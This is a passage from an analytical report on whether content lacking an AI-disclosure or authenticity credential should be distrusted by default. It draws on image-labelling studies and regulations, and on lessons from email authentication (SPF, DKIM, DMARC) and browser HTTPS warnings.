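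Rising average coverage can also mislead viewers, because a picture without a disclosure becomes much less likely to be AI-made but slightly more likely to be a deliberate fake. Suppose 30 of the 300 AI pictures come from determined deceivers, who never leave a mark. Those 30 make up 3% of the pictures without a disclosure when there is no coverage, 3.5% at 50% coverage, and 4.1% at 90%, when all 270 other AI pictures have a disclosure. Viewers who notice only that undisclosed pictures are less likely to be AI-made will believe more of the fakes.

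A careful viewer would use the coverage for the kind of picture in question instead of the average. In the earlier example of harmful content with 9.5% coverage, a missing disclosure lowers the odds that the content is AI-generated by less than a tenth. If somebody had a strong motive to fake a picture, the lack of a disclosure should hardly affect anyone's judgement of whether it is real.

### What a rule against unsigned pictures would hit

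Default distrust treats the lack of any signature as a warning. If half the AI pictures in the same feed carry a valid AI disclosure and 1% of the photographs carry an authenticity credential, a rule that demotes everything unsigned would demote 693 photographs and 150 AI pictures, so 82% of the demoted images would be authentic. The 1% is probably too high, given how few signed images IPTC found on news sites. If 90% of the photographs had a credential, the rule would demote 70 photographs and 150 AI pictures, and the authentic share would fall to 32%.

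The next table gives the authentic share of the demoted pictures for other combinations.

| AI pictures with a disclosure | 1% of photographs signed | 50% signed | 90% signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 54% | 19% |
| 50% | 82% | 70% | 32% |
| 90% | 96% | 92% | 70% |

A rule that demotes unsigned pictures becomes less accurate as more generators comply, because marked AI pictures leave the unsigned group while unsigned photographs stay in it. If a regulator got nearly every generator to mark its output but did nothing about cameras, the rule would demote almost only photographs. Signing more photographs would make it more accurate.

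Since 70% of the feed is authentic, about 70% of the pictures a platform demoted at random would be authentic too. Demoting unsigned pictures does better than chance only when a larger share of photographs than of AI pictures carries a signature. Having neither mark multiplies the odds that a picture is AI-made by (1 − E) / (1 − s), where s is the share of photographs that are signed. At 50% coverage and 1% signing, that factor is 0.505. An unsigned picture is then less likely than the average picture to be AI-made, so demoting unsigned pictures would do worse than demoting at random.

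At 50% coverage, about 79% of photographs would need a credential for at least half of the demoted pictures to be AI-made. At 90% coverage, about 96% would need one. Current cameras and news sites are far below both figures.

Such a rule catches every fake from a deceiver who cannot forge a credential, which no AI disclosure will ever do. But with 1% of photographs signed, it demotes 843 of the 1,000 pictures, most of them posted by people who have done nothing wrong. If 90% of photographs and 90% of AI pictures carried signatures, it would demote 100 pictures, including all 30 from the deceivers, and a platform could afford to have people review them.

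Researchers who write about the standard are similarly cautious. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a C2PA manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent", and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* concludes that missing credentials leave a picture's origin unresolved. This caution is right for authenticity credentials at present. If 1% of photographs have one, a missing credential raises the odds that a picture is AI-generated by about 1%, but if 90% had one, it would multiply those odds by ten, and investigators would be wrong to ignore it.

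### Do labels make unlabelled pictures more believable?

Researchers have tested what viewers conclude when only some items carry a label. In a 2020 study of fact-checking, Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some headlines make people slightly more inclined to believe the others, presumably because they assume that somebody has checked those too. This is called the implied truth effect, and according to the literature summary in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), it persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

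Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the same side effect with AI labels. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 mock posts, six with AI images and six with photographs from news outlets. A control group saw no labels. In two other groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried a label that read either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

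The labels lowered belief in labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations, and the two wordings had almost identical effects. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100). This rise was about a fifth as large as the drop for labelled images, compared with about a third in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments with headlines.

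A rise of 0.019 is small compared with what the labels justified. Half the images were real. Once three AI images were labelled, six of the remaining nine were real, or 67%, so someone who knew these numbers and could not otherwise tell the images apart should have become 17 percentage points more confident that an unlabelled image was real. The comparison is loose because participants did not know the numbers and could recognise some of the images by eye, but it suggests that they underreacted to the missing labels.

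*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* supports the side effect with a much larger sample. In its two survey experiments, with 11,044 people in total, labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works*, however, found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images. It attributes this to two responses that cancel out. Seeing labels on some images leads people to infer that the others are authentic, but it also reminds them that AI images are around and makes them more sceptical of everything.

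The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. *It Works When It Works* measured the effect on unlabelled AI images. When Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed unlabelled AI images and real photographs separately, they also found no significant rise for the AI images (0.011), only for the photographs (0.024). If that pattern is real, the side effect is mostly harmless, since it increases trust in real photographs. But the difference between the two figures was not significant, and the study was too small to settle the matter.

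Pawelczyk and colleagues also warn against judging the side effect only by its size relative to the main effect. A tiny increase in belief could still do harm if it applies to a lot of unlabelled misinformation. In their experiment, labels covered half the AI images, which is close to current coverage on large platforms. At 90% coverage, viewers would have a much better reason to trust unlabelled pictures, so the effect could well be larger.

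Authenticity credentials might help here. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that when Pennycook and colleagues added a "Verified" label to some headlines, it eliminated the implied truth effect, and unlabeled headlines no longer looked as if they had passed a check. A visible camera credential could do the same for photographs, but only if viewers saw it often enough to expect it.

### Reading a label as a verdict on the story

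An AI disclosure describes how a picture was made, but viewers often use its presence or absence to judge whether the accompanying story is true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,354 people in the United States and the EU judged news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw labels with some errors.

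The labels made people slightly more likely to reject false claims illustrated by AI images, raising the chance from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people in the groups with labels also believed more false claims next to human-made images and fewer true claims next to AI images.

The mistake that matters most for missing marks is taking the lack of an AI disclosure on a human-made image as a sign of honesty. For example, a genuine photograph of an old flood, reposted with a caption saying it is from today, correctly carries no disclosure. Someone who makes this mistake will believe the false caption more easily. Better marking cannot fix that, because the photograph is already correctly unmarked.

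To see whether labels improved judgement overall, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who cannot tell true from false scores 0. The group without labels averaged 0.47 and the groups with labels averaged 0.41. The difference is very small and barely significant (p = 0.046), but it does not support the hope that labels make people think harder about accuracy.

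Participants did not fully trust missing labels either. In the group where every label was correct, 67% said they had noticed AI images without one. The researchers acknowledge that the question may have prompted this answer. Even so, it suggests how viewers might respond on a real platform, where many AI images do lack labels. About three quarters of those who saw the labels still wanted them on social media.

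Results for other kinds of content vary:

- **News articles.** *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a representative sample of UK adults, half of whom saw an article labelled as AI-generated. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had limited effects beyond that.
- **Policy arguments.** *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Telling them that an AI or a human expert had written the message, or telling them nothing, made no significant difference to how persuasive it was.
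- **Science posts.** The Debrief reports on an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made misinformation more credible and correct information less so.

The result for misinformation in science posts is the opposite of what Höltervennhoff and colleagues found for false claims with AI images. Their study deserves more weight here because it was larger and tested pictures on news posts, which are largely what provenance mandates address. The evidence on accurate content is more consistent. AI labels reduced belief in true posts in both of these experiments and in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*. *It Works When It Works* is an exception because its labels changed what people thought about an image's origin but not whether they thought it was accurate.

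There is less evidence about how people interpret a missing authenticity credential. The closest test comes from Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), who showed 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. Some of the photographs had an agency credit, and some of the AI images had a label. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little between these versions. People's beliefs about the picture mattered more. Many thought even the real photograph was AI-generated, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. Adena and colleagues estimate that believing the picture was AI-generated lowered demand and the outlet's perceived quality by about 10 percentage points, even when the belief was wrong.

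Some viewers therefore already distrust authentic photographs, though no rule requires them to. An experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, summarised in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, suggests when this happens. They presented identical human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of either a person or an AI. The AI attribution reduced trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of both. Social media feeds are such a mixture, so viewers could easily take a notice that a picture's origin is unknown as an accusation.

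### California's "unknown provenance" label

California came close to requiring such a notice in 2024. AB 3211, a bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, passed the Assembly, but the Senate moved it to the inactive file on 31 August without a final vote. The last version, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), would have applied to platforms with at least two million monthly users in the state. They would have had to label a post as having "unknown provenance" if it had no provenance data or they could not read the data.

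The bill was a mild form of default distrust because it did not require platforms to demote or remove these posts. But it set penalties of up to $25,000 for each unintentional violation and up to $100,000 for each intentional or grossly negligent one. It would have taken effect on 1 July 2026.

In the example feed, with 1% of photographs signed and half the AI pictures marked, the "unknown provenance" label would appear on 843 of the 1,000 pictures. About 18% of those would be AI-made, compared with 30% of the whole feed. A label that appears on most pictures does little to help people decide what to check. The bill also required makers of new cameras and phones to offer signing, and to update older devices if this was feasible and secure, so the number of unknown pictures would have fallen over time. But owners could turn the feature off, and replacing the world's cameras takes years.

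Industry opposition to AB 3211 began well before the final text. In *Floor Alert AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024), TechNet, writing on behalf of several organisations, supported the bill's aim but objected that the April version held platforms to technically impossible standards. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued in *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* that the bill would create a false sense of security. In his scenario, a malicious user strips the watermark from a fake and uploads it as authentic, and the platform then labels it as authentic.

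Ball was writing about an earlier draft, and the scenario does not work under the final one. A fake without its watermark would have received the "unknown provenance" label, and the uploader would have needed a forged camera credential to get a better one. The label might have reduced the false sense of security by reminding viewers that a picture without an AI disclosure may not be a photograph. The experiments on AI labels did not test this. People might also have stopped noticing a label that appeared on nearly everything.

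California's later law deals with marks that exist. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, platforms can let users inspect them in the platform's own interface, in a downloaded copy of the file, or through a link to a website that displays the data.

### China's "suspected" label

China requires platforms to warn users about some content that has no machine-readable mark, but the missing mark is not enough to trigger the warning. Under the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since September 2025, platforms check a file's metadata for a mark and apply one of three labels:

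| What the platform finds | What it must tell users |
|---|---|
| A mark in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No mark, but the uploader declares AI use | The content might be AI-generated |
| No mark and no declaration, but a visible AI label or other traces of generation | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

A picture with no mark, no declaration and no detectable traces gets no label under the approach used by Douyin, the Chinese short-video app owned by ByteDance. Douyin requires creators to declare AI use and, if they don't, uses technical tools to find and label suspected AI material, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

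The "suspected" label can be far more accurate than default distrust because it requires positive evidence. Suppose a detector checks the 850 pictures without an AI disclosure in the example feed, catches 80% of the AI pictures, and wrongly flags 2% of the photographs. It flags 120 AI pictures and 14 photographs, so about 10% of the flagged pictures are authentic, compared with 82% under the rule against everything unsigned. With a poor detector that catches half the AI pictures and wrongly flags 10% of the photographs, the authentic share rises to 48%, which is still better than relying on missing signatures while so few photographs have them.

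The weakness is that a deceiver's picture gets no label if it fools the detector. In the example, the better detector misses 30 AI pictures, and viewers who rely on the "suspected" label will have more confidence in them. Default distrust would have caught those 30, but also nearly every real photograph.

### Platforms that reward or require a signature

No major platform appears to down-rank media just for being unsigned, though this is hard to confirm because platforms disclose little about how they rank posts. The measures that large platforms have made public mostly add information to content that has a credential. YouTube, for example, shows a "Captured with a camera" note when a creator has used a camera, program or app that attaches secure metadata about the video's origin and any changes to its sound or pictures. Viewers have to open the video's full description to find the note,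 so few will notice when it is missing. That is fortunate for now, because few cameras can produce it.

Divine, a small app for six-second videos modelled on Twitter's defunct Vine, is much stricter. New videos must either be recorded in the app or carry C2PA provenance, according to *diVine launches Vine reboot built with VGV*, by Very Good Ventures, which helped build the app. This is the strongest form of default distrust. Divine also uses other methods to detect AI content. It had around 100,000 users at its official launch in August 2026, according to CNN's report *A new app is bringing Vine back, with a very 2026 twist*, published by KSL.

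The rule is workable on Divine because the app supplies the camera. Anyone who records a video there meets the requirement without buying new equipment or learning about provenance, so nearly all authentic new videos can qualify. But people cannot post footage they already have from an ordinary phone or camera if it lacks C2PA provenance. That may be acceptable on an app for short comic videos, whose users can post their other footage elsewhere. A general platform that adopted the rule would shut out most of the photographs and videos people already have.

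Even this strict rule gives viewers limited assurance. ProofMode (2025), whose open-source software Divine chose for its verification badges, quotes Divine's warning that someone could film a staged event and still receive full verification.

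## What did email authentication achieve, and what did it cost?

Email providers apply default distrust on a far larger scale than Divine does. Gmail, Yahoo and Outlook.com require large senders to authenticate their messages and can refuse those that fail. These rules have made it harder to forge an address at a domain whose owner uses the system fully. They have done less to stop fraud, because fraudsters can authenticate messages from their own domains. They have also disrupted mailing lists and forwarding.

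### One message and three checks

Email's basic design dates from the 1980s and has little built-in security. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) explains that each message has two sender addresses. Mail servers use the envelope address during delivery, while the reader sees the From address. Without further checks, a sender can put anyone's address in either place.

Suppose an insurer emails a customer from its domain, insurer.example. The customer's mailbox provider first checks the message using the Sender Policy Framework (SPF). The insurer lists the IP addresses of servers that may send its mail in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains. The provider looks up the list for the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the server that delivered the message is on it.

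With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the insurer's server uses a private key to sign the body and some of the headers, including the From address, and states the signing domain in the message. The provider verifies the signature with the public key from that domain's DNS entry. The cryptography resembles that of a Content Credential, but the insurer needs no certificate because the signature only has to prove control of the domain.

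Neither check compares the domain it verified with the one the reader sees. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) adds that comparison. A message passes DMARC if

(SPF passes and its domain matches the From domain) or (DKIM passes and its domain matches the From domain)

The insurer also publishes a DMARC policy in DNS for messages that use its domain but fail the DMARC check. With a policy of "none", the insurer states no preference about how providers handle these messages. With "quarantine", it asks providers to treat them as suspicious, which usually means sending them to the spam folder. With "reject", it asks providers to refuse delivery.

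Suppose a fraudster sends the customer a message with the insurer's address in the From field. The fraudster uses their own server, domain and signing key, so SPF and DKIM both pass for the fraudster's domain. That domain doesn't match insurer.example, so the message fails DMARC. The provider will probably refuse the message if the insurer's policy is "reject", but it may well reach the inbox if the policy is "none".

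The fraudster could instead register insurer-claims.example, publish the right DNS records and use that domain in both addresses. A message sent this way would pass every check. The table compares these cases with two in which an intermediary handles a genuine message.

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Passes for the insurer's domain | Passes for the insurer's domain | Passes |
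| Forged From address | Passes for the fraudster's domain | Passes for the fraudster's domain | Fails |
| Lookalike domain | Passes for the lookalike | Passes for the lookalike | Passes |
| Genuine, forwarded unchanged | Usually fails | Passes for the insurer's domain | Passes |
| Genuine, sent through a mailing list that adds a footer | Passes at most for the list's domain | The insurer's signature fails | Fails |

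DMARC also helped providers interpret a missing mark. Länge and colleagues point out that a provider cannot tell whether the sender of a message without a DKIM signature is malicious or simply does not use DKIM. By publishing a strict DMARC policy, a domain owner announces that the domain's genuine mail is authenticated. A provider can then distrust an unsigned message in the insurer's name without distrusting one from a village choir that has published no policy.

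### From voluntary standards to compulsory ones

Industry groups began work on email authentication in 2004. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in E-Mail* (Wong and Schlitt, 2006) was the first SPF specification, published as an experiment. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, attached a note that there was no general technical consensus on it. SPF became a proposed standard only in 2014. The original DMARC specification followed in 2015, as an informational document from outside the IETF's process.

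Domain owners were slow to use DMARC while it was voluntary. In surveys of the million most popular websites' domains, collected in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), SPF use rose from 36.7% in 2014 to 49.2% in 2018, and DMARC use rose from 0.5% to 5.1%.

Authentication was already common when measured by messages instead of domains. Google's *Internet-wide efforts to fight email phishing are working* (2013) reported that 91.4% of non-spam messages to Gmail came from senders who used SPF or DKIM, and an update put the figure for 2016 at 97.4%. The two measures differ because a few large senders account for much of the mail, just as a few image services account for many of the pictures. But only about 162,000 domains had DMARC policies in 2016, so forgers could still impersonate many others.

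A government order produced much faster adoption within a limited group. In 2017, the United States required its civilian federal agencies to deploy SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and to move to a "reject" policy within a year. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a comparison of national rules on email security, reports that DMARC use among those agencies rose from about 14% when the order was issued to over 91% eighteen months later. The government could identify every agency and give it instructions, which no regulator can do for everyone who sends email.

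Mailbox providers had a different kind of influence because they could refuse to deliver mail. Gmail began requiring some form of authentication from all senders in 2022. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules for bulk senders, starting in February 2024. Google applies its rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy, and make sure at least one of the verified domains matches the domain in the From address.

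Microsoft introduced similar rules for Outlook.com and its other consumer services on 5 May 2025. BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported that Microsoft would now return messages that failed to the sender with an error, whereas previously they might have gone to the spam folder. Google tightened its enforcement in November 2025 by adding temporary and permanent rejections, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

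The IETF moved DMARC onto its standards track on 20 May 2026. By then, Google and Yahoo had required bulk senders to use it for about two years.

### Many domains publish a policy of "none"

The providers' rules led many domain owners to publish DMARC records. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains added authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. Valimail and several other companies that measure adoption sell email authentication services, so they have a commercial interest in showing that much remains to be done. Their results vary with the domains they scan, but all show that far more domains publish a policy than enforce one. In the table, enforcing means a policy of "quarantine" or "reject".

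| Domains scanned in 2026 | Publish a DMARC record | Enforce a policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million domains (DMARCguard) | 30.4% | 12.8% |
| Top 1.8 million (EasyDMARC) | 52.1% | 22.9% |
| Top million (Internet Society) | 45.8% | 21.5% |
| Separate sample of ranked domains (Internet Society) | 58.1% | 37.2% |

EasyDMARC (2026) has the best data on change over time. Among the 1.8 million domains it covers, the number with a DMARC record rose from 523,921 in 2023 to 937,931 in 2026, and the number that enforced one rose from 233,249 to 411,935. The rules got many more domains to publish a record, but the share of those domains that enforced it was about 44% in both years.

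Google and Yahoo accept a DMARC policy of "none", so a sender can comply without asking anyone to act on forged messages. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the internet's development, found that a very large number of domains stopped at that minimum. In its scan of the top million domains, the share of DMARC domains with an enforcing policy fell by 0.44 percentage points in a month.

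Some caution is reasonable because companies often use outside services for newsletters, invoices or payroll, and a strict policy can block genuine messages if one of those services is misconfigured. Länge and colleagues therefore recommend starting with "none", collecting reports of failures, and moving to "reject" after fixing the problems. But Palisade's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026) found that 20.5% of domains with a DMARC record were not set up to receive the main kind of report. Owners who choose "none" and collect no reports get little from DMARC beyond meeting the providers' rules.

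### Less forgery, but how much less fraud?

Google reports that Gmail users received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages after the 2022 requirement (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). Unauthenticated messages fell by a further 65%, or 265 billion, in 2024, according to Google's results, as cited by Valimail.

These figures combine several changes, because some forgers gave up or had their messages refused, while many honest senders started authenticating their mail. Google's report that 50% more bulk senders had begun to follow good practice suggests that the second group was substantial. The figures therefore show that the rules changed how people send email, but they do not show how many fraudulent messages disappeared.

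The fall was also modest compared with the volume of unwanted mail. Kumaran said Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, or about 5.5 trillion a year. The fall of 265 billion messages is roughly 5% of that, though this gives only a sense of scale because the two figures measure different things.

DMARC was meant to stop only some kinds of fraud. The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), states that it directly combats only forgery of an exact domain. It does not cover lookalike domains, or a false display name such as "Your Insurer" in front of an unrelated address. The standard adds that anyone, "even a bad actor", can publish an SPF record and pass the check, and that a message can carry a valid DKIM signature from a criminal's domain.

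Mailbox providers don't seem to publish the share of spam that passes authentication, so the evidence on spammers who authenticate their mail is indirect. In addition to requiring authentication, Google tells bulk senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, which is 15 complaints for a sender of 5,000 messages a day. This limit would be unnecessary if authenticated senders did not send spam.

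Google also did not credit authentication for a later fall in scams. In *Email scams surge over the holiday*, Wen (2024) reported that Gmail users saw 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, and credited new AI models, including one that blocked 20% more spam than before. The bulk-sender rules took effect between the two periods and may have helped, but Wen does not mention them. The most common scams that season were false invoices, invented celebrity endorsements and extortion threats, none of which requires a forged domain.

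Authentication helps filters indirectly. M3AAWG (2026), an industry group that works against messaging abuse, explains that receivers can judge an authenticated domain by its mailing history. A forger who could otherwise exploit and damage a bank's good reputation has to build up a reputation for a new domain or take over an account at an old one.

Protection is also uneven. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined 129 organisations in March 2026 and found that 60% had no enforced DMARC policy, which left their domains open to forgery. Google had observed years earlier that phishers were moving to unprotected domains as others adopted protection. An insurer that enforces DMARC protects its own domain, but its customers may still receive email that forges the domain of a shipping company that does not.

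### Mailing lists and forwarded mail

Mailing lists conflict with DMARC because they resend other people's messages. A list typically keeps the author's address in the From field but sends from its own server, so any SPF pass is for the list's domain, not the author's. Many lists also add a footer or subject tag, which breaks the author's DKIM signature. The message then fails DMARC even though the person named in the From field wrote it and the subscribers asked to receive it.

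When someone posts to a mailing list from a domain with a DMARC "reject" policy, subscribers' email providers may refuse the message. The list software often treats refusals as a sign that a subscriber's address no longer works, and after enough of them it unsubscribes that person, even though neither the subscriber nor the list's operator has done anything wrong.

List operators responded by changing the From address. A message from bob@example.com may appear to come from bob=example.com@user.somelist.example, a domain that the list controls and can authenticate. Herr and Levine call such workarounds "far from ideal" but firmly established. The IETF group that revised DMARC had to do the same on its own list. *DMARCbis WGLC Significant(ish) Issue* (2024), a discussion from that list, shows a rewritten address for Todd Herr, one of the standard's editors. Rewriting gets the messages delivered,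 but the From address, which DMARC was designed to protect, no longer uses the author's domain.

Engineers also developed a technical remedy, the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which lets an intermediary record and sign the results of the checks it ran before changing a message. The next provider can then decide whether to trust that record. Herr and Levine report that after a decade of work on ARC and other methods, none has become widely used.

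Simple forwarding causes fewer failures because it usually leaves the DKIM signature intact. But mail that depends on SPF alone can fail when it is forwarded, for example by a university from an alumni address. In the thread *Fully functional email address*, IETF area director Paul Wouters said he had mostly stopped using the IETF's own forwarding addresses because anti-spam measures had made them unreliable.

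The 2026 standard reverses some earlier advice in response. DMARCTrust's *New RFC 9989 for DMARC and updated guidance for postmasters* (2026) explains that experts had long recommended "reject" as the final stage of deployment. Herr and Levine now advise against it for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. They also tell mailbox providers not to refuse a message solely because of a "reject" policy, and to treat it as suspicious if they have no other information. They doubt this will change much, since few providers have made allowances for mailing lists, though Google exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from its matching requirement.

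### Small senders and large mailbox providers

Someone who runs a small mail server can use SPF, DKIM and DMARC without paying for a certificate, so the main burden is the time and skill needed to set them up correctly. In a survey by the email company Mailgun, 36.9% of respondents were unfamiliar with the 2024 rules requiring authentication, though some of them may have sent too little mail to need to know.

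Senders below the threshold of 5,000 messages a day still face some requirements. Gmail's 2022 rule applies to everyone, and Office Watch's *Stricter requirements for mass mailings to Microsoft mailboxes* advises even families and individuals with their own domains to meet Microsoft's bulk standards, because other mail systems use the same checks to identify spam. A growing organisation also has to be careful with occasional large mailings, because Google adds up messages from all of a domain's subdomains and permanently classifies a sender as bulk once it reaches the threshold.

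A small sender can comply fully and still have trouble building a reputation. In a 2019 exchange between network operators, John Levine, who later co-edited the DMARC standard, said that Google accepted mail from his server and mailing lists without difficulty. Bjørn (2019) replied that statistical filters may block small senders because too few Gmail users want their mail for the data to show it. Neither offered measurements. Levine's experience shows that small operators can succeed, but most small operators are not experts on email standards.

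Recipients have also lost some control over what reaches them, because they cannot retrieve a rejected message as they could one in the spam folder. BetaNews reported that adding a sender to Outlook's safe list does not prevent a rejection under Microsoft's rules. One reader commented under Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* that they had missed an important message from a major journal until a collaborator who used Gmail forwarded a copy.

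The rules gave more influence to a few companies that already had a lot. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, according to Wen, so few businesses can do without Google accepting their mail. This let Google impose conditions that go beyond proving identity, such as one-click unsubscribing and the limit on complaints. Most recipients probably welcome both, but Google set them without the approval of a standards body and can change them. It already says that it will probably require both SPF and DKIM to match the From address eventually.

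### Does the comparison hold for AI-generated content?

Email shows that distrusting unsigned content by default can work without control over the software people use. Anyone can download an open-source mail server and configure it to sign nothing, much as anyone can run an image model without a watermark. Nobody compelled the server's developers to prevent this. Instead, mailbox providers refused unsigned messages, and honest senders signed so their mail would be delivered.

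Authenticity credentials could spread for the same reason. If newsrooms refused unsigned photographs, professional photographers would have a strong incentive to buy cameras that sign. Anyone trying to pass off an image from an open-weight model as a photograph would then need a false credential, whether or not the model had added a watermark.

The comparison with email offers much less support for AI disclosures, because a signature helps an email get delivered, while a deceiver gains by leaving an AI disclosure out. The equivalent in email would be a rule that fraudsters must label their messages as fraudulent, which no provider could enforce by refusing messages without the label.

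Default settings can still spread AI disclosures among careless users, and email offers some evidence for this. After adjusting for domain popularity, the Internet Society found DMARC records on 89.4% of domains that receive mail through Microsoft 365 and 80.6% of those using Google Workspace, compared with 58.1% of all domains in its sample. Large hosted services probably make adoption easier, although their customers may also have more technical help.

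Another important difference is that Google waited until nearly all legitimate mail to Gmail was authenticated before requiring authentication of everyone. By 2016, only 2.6% of legitimate messages lacked it, and the requirement came in 2022. If half of all spam lacked authentication when 2.6% of legitimate mail did, missing authentication would multiply the odds that a message was spam by 0.5 / 0.026 ≈ 19. If spammers authenticated their messages as often as everyone else, it would not change the odds. So few photographs are signed that a platform copying Gmail's rule now would be acting at a much earlier stage of adoption.

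Every valid email must also contain a From address for DMARC to check, but a picture needs no such field. If a news agency announced that it signs all its photographs, a platform could distrust an unsigned file that names the agency in its metadata. But a deceiver can leave the metadata blank and put the agency's name in the caption, or attribute the picture to an anonymous witness.

Social media, like email, has a few large gatekeepers, and those companies could make credentials worthwhile almost overnight. But refusing content is riskier for them than for an email provider. A social platform that refuses an unsigned photograph turns away its own user, who may take it to a competitor, whereas Gmail is usually refusing a stranger's message on its user's behalf.

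Platforms also alter what they distribute, as mailing lists do. C2PA allows chains of signed manifests for re-compressed pictures, similar to what ARC was meant to do for email. ARC failed to spread, which is a reason for caution about C2PA's chains. Provenance has the advantage that only a few large platforms would have to adopt them, while mailing lists run on many separate servers.

The low price of a domain has limited what email signatures can prove. A fraudster whose domain gets a bad reputation can register another for a few dollars. Email providers respond by tracking how a domain behaves over thousands of messages, but a person who posts a single photograph of a flood would have no such history. The maintainers of C2PA's trust list therefore have to rely more on controlling who gets a certificate. If certificates are as easy to get as domains, deceivers will sign their fakes. If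 certificates are expensive or require proof of identity, fewer deceivers will get one, but many amateur photographers and anonymous witnesses will also go without.

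## What happened when browsers and phone networks began to distrust the unsigned?

Browsers helped make secure connections almost universal by warning people about sites that lacked them. The warnings began only after free certificates had removed most of the cost of securing a site. US phone carriers have had to sign calls since 2021, but only about half of calls arrived signed in August 2026, and Americans still receive more than four billion robocalls a month. In both cases, fraudsters obtained valid signatures of their own.

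### From padlock to warning page

HTTPS is the secure version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. It encrypts the connection and uses a certificate to confirm that the site controls its domain, so someone on the same café network cannot read or change the page on the way.

Until the mid-2010s, site owners usually had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates to the public in December 2015. It gives a random code to a program on the site's server, and the program publishes the code at an agreed address on the domain. Let's Encrypt then checks that the code is there. The program can renew the certificate the same way without anyone's help.

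At first, browsers only rewarded sites that used HTTPS, by showing a padlock next to the address. Google also gave these sites a small advantage in its search rankings from 2014. Its browser, Chrome, started warning people about sites without HTTPS in 2017.

| Date | What Chrome does when a page lacks HTTPS | Share of page loads over HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Shows no padlock | 30–45% |
| January 2017 | Shows "Not secure" if the page asks for a password or card number | Over half on desktop computers |
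| July 2018 | Shows "Not secure" on every such page | At least 68% on Windows and Android |
| October 2026 (planned) | Asks before opening a public site | 95–99% |

According to Google (2025), the share reached 95–99% around 2020 and has largely levelled off since. The last step in the table started as an optional setting in 2022. SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Turn HTTPS on by Default for Public Sites* (2025) reports that Google then tested it on a small percentage of users before scheduling it for everyone. People can still click through the warning.

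Google made Chrome's warnings more intrusive as the number of pages they affected fell. If Chrome had shown a warning before every page without HTTPS in 2015, it would have interrupted 55–70% of page loads, and many users would probably have switched browsers. Now it would interrupt 1–5%. The default affects even fewer because it covers only public sites, which leaves out pages such as a home router's settings page that cannot easily get a certificate from a public authority.

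It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed to the move to HTTPS. HTTPS already accounted for more than half of desktop page loads before the first warning appeared, so lower costs and other incentives must have driven much of the early adoption. The warnings gave the remaining site owners a reason to switch by alerting visitors to a problem they would otherwise not have noticed.

### Phishing sites with valid certificates

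A certificate from Let's Encrypt proves control of a domain but not the owner's honesty. The fraudster who registered insurer-claims.example to send authenticated email could also get a free certificate for a website there. PhishLabs, a security company, found HTTPS on about 25% of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2017, 49% a year later and 84% at the end of 2020.

Many people thought the padlock meant a site was trustworthy. In a 2021 study by Google, only 11% of participants understood what it meant. Chrome removed the word "Secure" from beside the padlock in 2018 and replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon in 2023. Google explained that nearly all phishing sites now used HTTPS, so the padlock did not help people recognise them.

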